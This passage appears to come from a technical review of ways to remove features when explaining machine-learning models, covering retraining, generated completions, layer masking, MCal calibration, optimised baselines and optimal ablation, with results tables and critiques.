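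As with A and B, the analyst can keep one feature fixed and change the other, for instance by leaving the rating at four stars and changing "wonderful" to "dreadful". Four-star reviews rarely call a film dreadful, so this swap also produces an out-of-distribution input. Smaller changes, such as "wonderful" to "decent", reduce the problem, and some datasets contain real reviews whose words and ratings disagree.

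Making the same word swap with and without a mask elsewhere in the text would test for the gap more directly. Suppose that changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.02 in the complete review, but by 0.30 after the analyst masks an uninformative word such as "the". Hiding "the" removes almost no evidence, so the mask token must have changed how the model treats the other words. If the two drops are about equal for many words and reviews, masked inputs are a better guide to how the model treats complete ones.

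Researchers could also test mask-based attributions with planted shortcuts, like those of Bastings and colleagues. A model that has learned the shortcut should ignore the other words whenever the special token is visible, so the test would measure how much credit the attributions still give to those words.

### The smallest unit that a mask can hide

A model trained to accept masks of one particular unit can't be used to measure the effect of removing anything smaller. When a vision transformer divides a photograph into 196 patches, any combination of them can be hidden, but each patch is 16 pixels wide. A patch on the edge of a pair of sunglasses also contains some cheek, so hiding it removes both, and the score can't show which one mattered. Painting half of the patch black would be more precise, but the model never learned to handle that kind of input.

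Developers can choose smaller units before training. Jethani and colleagues masked single pixels in their digit experiments. But with single pixels as units, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them instead of 196, and removing one changes almost nothing because its neighbours have nearly the same colour.

The same limit applies to text. Masking "loved" hides both its meaning and its past tense, and masking a capitalised word hides both the word and the capitals. To test whether the tense matters, the analyst can instead replace "loved" with "love" and compare the outputs for the two complete sentences. A mask also can't remove a property of the tokens' arrangement, such as word order.

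## Alternatives when the model cannot be trained with masks

Analysts often have to explain a model they can't fine-tune. Its owner may keep the weights private, or a regulator may have approved one fixed version. Analysts can train a surrogate on the model's outputs, but this requires a separate training run, and the surrogate may not match the original. Other methods keep the model's weights fixed and change either the baseline, the calculation inside the network, or the final output. One older test trains new models to check whether a ranking of features is right.

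### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues called their test "remove and retrain". The analyst computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images. A good ranking should lower the new network's accuracy more than a random ranking does, because it removes more information. Many popular attribution methods failed to beat the random ranking.

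Retraining needs the original model only for the attributions, but it requires the training data and a lot of computation. Comparing four attribution methods at five removal levels with five seeds each takes 100 training runs. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that retraining may be infeasible if the masks vary widely in shape, and that the new network is only a stand-in for the one the analyst wanted to explain.

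The test can also reject a correct ranking when features duplicate each other. Suppose a dataset has a feature A, an exact copy B and an irrelevant feature C, and the model returns A. A correct ranking puts A first and gives B and C zero. After the analyst removes A, a new model can use B, so accuracy doesn't fall. If the analyst breaks the tie by removing C next, accuracy still doesn't fall, and the ranking looks wrong.

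Madsen and colleagues compared their results for masked fine-tuning with those from a recursive form of the test, which recomputes the attributions after each round of retraining. The model trained without A has to rely on B, so B ranks above C. The analyst removes B next, and accuracy drops to chance. This solves the problem of duplicates, but the second ranking describes the retrained model rather than the original, and the rounds have to run one after another.

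Remove-and-retrain is better than a learned mask token for questions about the data, such as whether the edges of an X-ray contain enough information for a diagnosis. Each new model trains on the exact removal being tested, so it doesn't have to generalise from other masking rates.

### Generated completions

An analyst who can only query a model can fill each gap several times with a generative model and average the outputs. With K completions, the estimate is

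$$\hat g(x_S) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S, \tilde x^{(k)}\big), \qquad \tilde x^{(k)} \sim q(\,\cdot\mid x_S)$$

where q is the generator's distribution over fillings. If q matches the real data, the estimate approaches the output of an ideal surrogate as K grows.

The number of completions needed depends on how much the classifier's output varies between them. In the earlier example, the word before "good" was "not" in 39% of reviews and a word like "very" in the rest. The probability of "negative" was 0.95 with "not" and 0.05 with the other words, so the correct average is 0.40. An estimate from one completion has a standard deviation of 0.44, which falls to 0.14 with ten completions and 0.04 with 100. Explaining a 25-word review by occlusion with 100 completions per word takes 2,500 completions and 2,501 runs of the classifier, compared with 26 runs with a mask token.

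Computing Shapley values can take as few as one completion per subset, because the formula averages over many subsets and the sampling errors can cancel out. The generator still has to run for every subset.

More samples don't correct a bad generator. If a generator trained on general web text produces "not" only 10% of the time, the average output approaches 0.14 instead of 0.40, and the importance of "not" rises from 0.55 to 0.81 even though the classifier is the same.

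A generator can also put evidence back, as in the husky example of Picard and colleagues. If the analyst hides the dog instead of the snow, the generator may paint more snow in its place. The classifier could become more confident, which would give the dog a negative score. Balasubramanian and Feizi also point out that a generator may redraw a dog's hidden snout.

These examples are objections to all conditional removal, with or without a generator. An ideal surrogate would give the same output as a generator-based method, because it averages over the same likely snow and snouts without generating them. Picard and colleagues have a different goal, which is a baseline that carries no information from the rest of the image.

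Generated completions make the most sense when the analyst can only query the model and has a good generator of similar data. They keep the model's inputs realistic without leaving a visible mask, and the analyst can measure the sampling error by repeating the calculation.

### Layer masking

Layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi developed for convolutional networks, hides part of an image by changing how the network processes it. A convolutional layer slides a small window over its input and computes each output cell from the cells in the window. Layer masking passes a second grid through the network alongside the image, with a one for each visible cell and a zero for each hidden cell. At each convolutional or pooling layer with a small window, it does the following:

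1. Set the hidden cells to zero, which erases their content.
2. Fill the hidden cells along the edge with the average of their visible neighbours, then repeat this further inwards until the filled strip is as wide as the layer's window. A hidden cell that touches visible cells with values 2, 4 and 6 gets the value 4.
3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Mark an output cell as visible if its window contained at least one visible cell, and as hidden otherwise.

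Where the network adds the outputs of two branches, a cell stays visible only if it is visible in both. Near the end, the network normally averages each feature over the whole image, but layer masking averages over only the visible cells.

The filling in the second step prevents a sharp edge between the image and the zeros, which would activate the network's edge detectors. The area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve, averaged over several ways of dividing and masking the images, was 0.440 with grey paint, 0.450 with layer masking but no filling, and 0.560 with layer masking and filling. Nearly all the improvement over grey paint therefore depends on avoiding the artificial edge.

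The fourth step shrinks the hidden area. In a plain stack of layers with windows three cells wide that move one cell at a time, a hole 16 cells wide loses one cell on each side per layer and disappears after eight layers. Later layers then treat the whole image as visible, including features that came only from the filled border. The rule for branches slows the shrinking in networks such as ResNet-50.

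The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as random patches of 16 by 16 pixels disappear from ImageNet photographs. Higher is better.

| Network | Black paint | Grey paint | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| ResNet-50, trained partly with grey areas | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet, trained partly with grey areas | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |

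Layer masking worked much better than grey fill for ordinary networks, but grey fill worked better for networks trained on images with greyed-out areas. The patches were square and randomly placed, so their outlines couldn't have revealed the object. Layer masking is therefore a good substitute for mask training, but networks that have already had such training usually do better with the baseline used in it.

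Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations of the ordinary ResNet-50. After the researchers used grey paint to cover the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest, accuracy was 33.4% if LIME had used layer masking, 60.9% if it had used grey paint and 70.1% if it had used black. Lower accuracy is better in this test. Covering the patches with grey should have favoured the grey version of LIME, which makes the advantage of layer masking more convincing.

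Layer masking needs no training, but the analyst must have the model's weights and replace every layer with its masking version. It doesn't work for transformers, whose layers mix information from the whole image at once. Its main advantage over a learned mask token is that it can hide an area of any shape, down to single pixels, whereas a mask token for patches hides a whole patch.

### Correcting the outputs with MCal

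MCal, which Sridhar and colleagues published in March 2026, leaves both the network and the masked input unchanged and corrects the logits. If z is the list of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where W is a square matrix and b is a list with one number per class. Fitting uses pairs of a complete input x and a masked copy x′. The loss is the cross-entropy between the corrected output for x′ and the class that the model predicts for x:

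$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Big[\log\sum_j e^{r_j} - r_{\hat y(x)}\Big],\qquad r = Wf(x') + b$$

f(x′) is the vector of logits, and ŷ(x) is the predicted class for the complete input. Bias usually grows with the masking rate, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate map for each rate and using the one whose rate is closest to the input's.

The loss is convex in W and b. This is because the corrected logits r are linear in W and b, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and subtracting a linear term or averaging over examples preserves convexity. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best one, as it can when fine-tuning a network.

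This guarantee applies only to the loss, which trains the map to give the original class a probability of 1, even if the model was only 60% confident in that class on the complete input. At a masking rate of zero, scaling up all the logits always lowers the loss, so longer fitting makes every prediction more certain. Using the model's original probabilities as the target would avoid this flaw and keep the loss convex.

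MCal needs only logits for complete and masked inputs. In tests of how much data it needs, each fit took at most five seconds. Each map has 20 parameters for a model with four classes, but about a million for one with 1,000 classes, which can lead to overfitting. Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalizing large weights or using a diagonal W, which has only 2,000 parameters for 1,000 classes.

They tested MCal on medical data with a vision transformer for images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B for exam questions, and XGBoost for tables. The scores below measure how much class frequencies diverge, averaged over masking rates, so lower is better. The third column shows models fine-tuned with each feature hidden half the time. The fourth shows attention masking for images and text, and XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values for tables.

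| Dataset | No correction | Fine-tuned with masks | Attention masking or built-in handling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0268 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (patient records) | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0814 | 0.0050 |
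| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (fetal heart monitoring) | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest score on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, brain MRI, fine-tuning's score was about eleven times lower than MCal's. The comparison favours MCal because it uses a separate map for each masking rate, while a single fine-tuned model handles all the rates after training mostly on inputs with about half their features hidden. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal map typically does worse than fine-tuning, although it sometimes does better in longer runs on tabular data.

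One of the simpler corrections in the same comparison divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature. A positive temperature can't change the top class, so it shouldn't change the score either. The score stays the same on the three tabular datasets but rises from 0.189 to 0.781 on MedMCQA, so at least that result is hard to trust.

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) proposes a related method, ReCalX, which recalibrates the model's confidence on altered inputs, whereas MCal mainly targets the shift towards certain classes.

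### Is missingness bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often "a superficial artifact" of the model's outputs that can be fixed without retraining. Their accuracy results partly support this. On the three datasets for which they plot accuracy, the corrected models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate. Where accuracy improved, the logits for masked inputs must have contained useful information that the original output didn't reflect.

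Low divergence alone doesn't show that a correction has recovered how the model uses the visible features. Suppose 50 of 100 masked scans contain a visible tumour, but a model classifies 90 of the 100 as healthy. Shifting the logits until it classifies 50 as healthy restores the class frequencies exactly. But if the logits no longer depend on whether a tumour is visible, about half the classifications will still be wrong.

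Correcting a network's outputs cannot recover information that the network has already lost. The best possible correction gives the probability of each original class conditional on the logits for the masked input, whereas an ideal surrogate trained on the same target conditions on the visible features themselves. If two scans have different visible features but produce the same logits, MCal must give them the same output, while a surrogate can give them different outputs. This matters because Jain and colleagues found that missingness bias also hinders a model's use of the visible parts of an image.

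This kind of correction changes some explanations very little. Suppose a binary classifier with a single output score gives −1.0, 0.2 and 0.5 when each of three words is removed in turn. Occlusion ranks the first word highest because removing it lowers the score most. Each text is missing one word, so the correction applies the same map to all three scores. If the map adds 1, the scores become 0, 1.2 and 1.5, and the ranking stays the same. Any map with a positive slope preserves the order, so it cannot fix a ranking that the unfamiliar baseline made wrong. The ranking can change with several classes, or with methods such as LIME and SHAP that combine different masking rates.

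Sridhar and colleagues report better sufficiency for LIME and SHAP on the brain scans after correction. But sufficiency improves when the model is more confident on masked inputs, which is what MCal is trained to achieve. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the training target and isn't evidence of better rankings.

The researchers also applied MCal to selected MedQA questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, a model available only through an online service. In a question about a drug's side effects, the correction raised the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a known sign of the drug's toxicity. They say that such changes still need to be validated by medical experts and tested for faithfulness.

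MCal has the clearest advantage over a learned mask token when a service returns logits or equivalent probabilities but doesn't let the analyst train the model. If the service returns only text, the analyst can't fit MCal.

### An image that activates no features

Picard and colleagues optimise a baseline image to give one particular network no evidence for any class. They search for an image that produces zeros in the penultimate layer, just before the logits. The logits then come only from the last layer's bias terms, which are the same for every input.

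An unrestricted search could produce strange patterns of pixels, so the researchers describe the image as a sum of waves. They fix the strength r of each wave to its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases φ, which determine how the waves line up:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|_2^2, \qquad x^* = \mathcal F^{-1}\big(re^{i\varphi^*}\big)$$

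Here f_ℓ is the network up to the penultimate layer, and 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The analyst needs access to the network's weights, but runs the optimisation only once per network and can then use the image for every explanation. The optimisation isn't convex, so it may not find the best image.

On the two measures Picard and colleagues proposed, this baseline removed information more efficiently than the fixed baselines while keeping images closer to the training data. The optimised images looked very different for different networks, which supports the researchers' view that no single image is blank for every model.

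However, a baseline optimised to be blank as a whole image may not be blank when only part of it is used. Occlusion pastes one patch of it into a photograph, where the patch has new surroundings and edges, and the objective doesn't require its effect there to be zero. A baseline with zeros in the penultimate layer may also be far from the training data in that layer, because its distance to the nearest training image equals the length of the shortest training representation.

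The optimised baseline is most useful for comparing attribution methods on a frozen image classifier, where every method needs the same baseline and training a new model would change what the researchers are comparing. It can also be used with networks that have no mask token or other symbol for missing content.

### Optimal ablation

Researchers also remove parts of the network itself, such as a neuron or an attention head, to find out what they do. This is called ablation, and it raises the same question of what to put in the gap. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, choose the constant that does the least damage. If 𝓜_A(x, a) is the frozen model's output with component A set to the value a, the optimal constant is

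$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X,a),\,\mathcal{M}(X)\big)\big]$$

where the loss 𝓛 measures how far the altered output is from the original one. Li and Janson start from the component's average value and improve it by gradient descent.

They distinguish two ways a replacement can cause damage. Deletion removes information that the later layers need. Spoofing inserts wrong information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts later layers in a state they never encountered in training. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes the component's information completely, so any damage beyond that of a* must come from spoofing.

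No such replacement can have a lower expected loss than a*. By definition, a* is the constant with the lowest expected loss, and the expected loss of a random replacement is the average of the expected losses of the constants it might take. But a* may still cause spoofing, since every available value may convey some information to the later layers.

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2-small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as the component's average, and 17.7% as much as its value on a random other prompt. If using the optimal constant is close to pure deletion, most of the component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the zeros.

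The method optimises for lower damage, so these percentages don't prove that it ranks components better. As a separate check, the researchers compared its rankings and those of the other methods with rankings from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the optimal constant, 0.825 for the average and 0.590 for zeros. Counterfactual ablation is also an imperfect standard, because its values still depend on the original prompt.

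In another experiment, they trained a constant, similar to a learned mask token, to replace the embeddings of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" in prompts about facts, while GPT-2-XL stayed frozen. They then restored individual parts of the network to their original values to find where the model retrieves the fact. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with 20.2% when random noise hid the subject. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

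The researchers chose the constant partly to maximize this recovery, so the higher peak is less surprising than the low values for the middle layers. Together, the peak and the low values make the important layers easier to identify.

The same idea could provide a mask embedding for a frozen text classifier. With R_e for the rule that replaces the words in A with the embedding e, the analyst would minimise

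$$\mathbb{E}_{X,A}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(R_e(X,A)),\,f(X)\big)\big]$$

over e alone, using random sets A. This trains several hundred numbers instead of the whole network, though it still requires gradients through the model. Li and Janson didn't test whether such an embedding gives more faithful scores for input words.

Optimal ablation fits the baseline to a frozen model instead of training the model to handle a mask. In the small dataset where B equals A 90% of the time, a frozen model that returns whatever number it receives for A has never learned to infer A from B. The same constant must replace A whether B is 0 or 1, and the best constant is 0.5. On the input A = B = 1, this replacement lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, as independent draws do, and B gets no credit. With an ideal mask token, the output would be 0.9. An analyst who wants to credit only the features the frozen model uses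 may therefore prefer the optimal constant, provided the model responds sensibly to it.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a task, includes optimal ablation among its baselines. The benchmark's own tests use counterfactual values, partly because a component can take those values, whereas a constant may be one it never produces. Li and Janson had objected in 2024 that counterfactual prompts need careful design for each task and may not exist for more general behavior.

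### Comparison of the alternatives

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main weakness | Better than a learned mask token when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain | Training data and attributions for all of it | A new training run for each ranking, removal level and seed | Describes the new models | The question is what information the data contains |
| Generated completions | Model outputs and a generator | Many runs of both models per explanation | Depends on the generator | The model is available only through queries and a good generator exists |
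| Layer masking | Weights and code of a convolutional network | One modified run per masked image | Doesn't work for transformers | The analyst needs to hide an exact shape |
| MCal | Logits for complete and masked inputs | Seconds of fitting per masking rate, plus the model runs to collect the logits | Can't recover information missing from the logits | A service returns logits but doesn't allow training |
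| Optimised image baseline | Weights of an image classifier | One optimisation per network | A patch of the blank image may not be blank | Researchers are comparing attribution methods on a frozen network |
| Optimal ablation | Weights and sample inputs | One optimisation per component or set of components | The frozen model may misread even the best constant | The target is an internal component, or unused features should get no credit |
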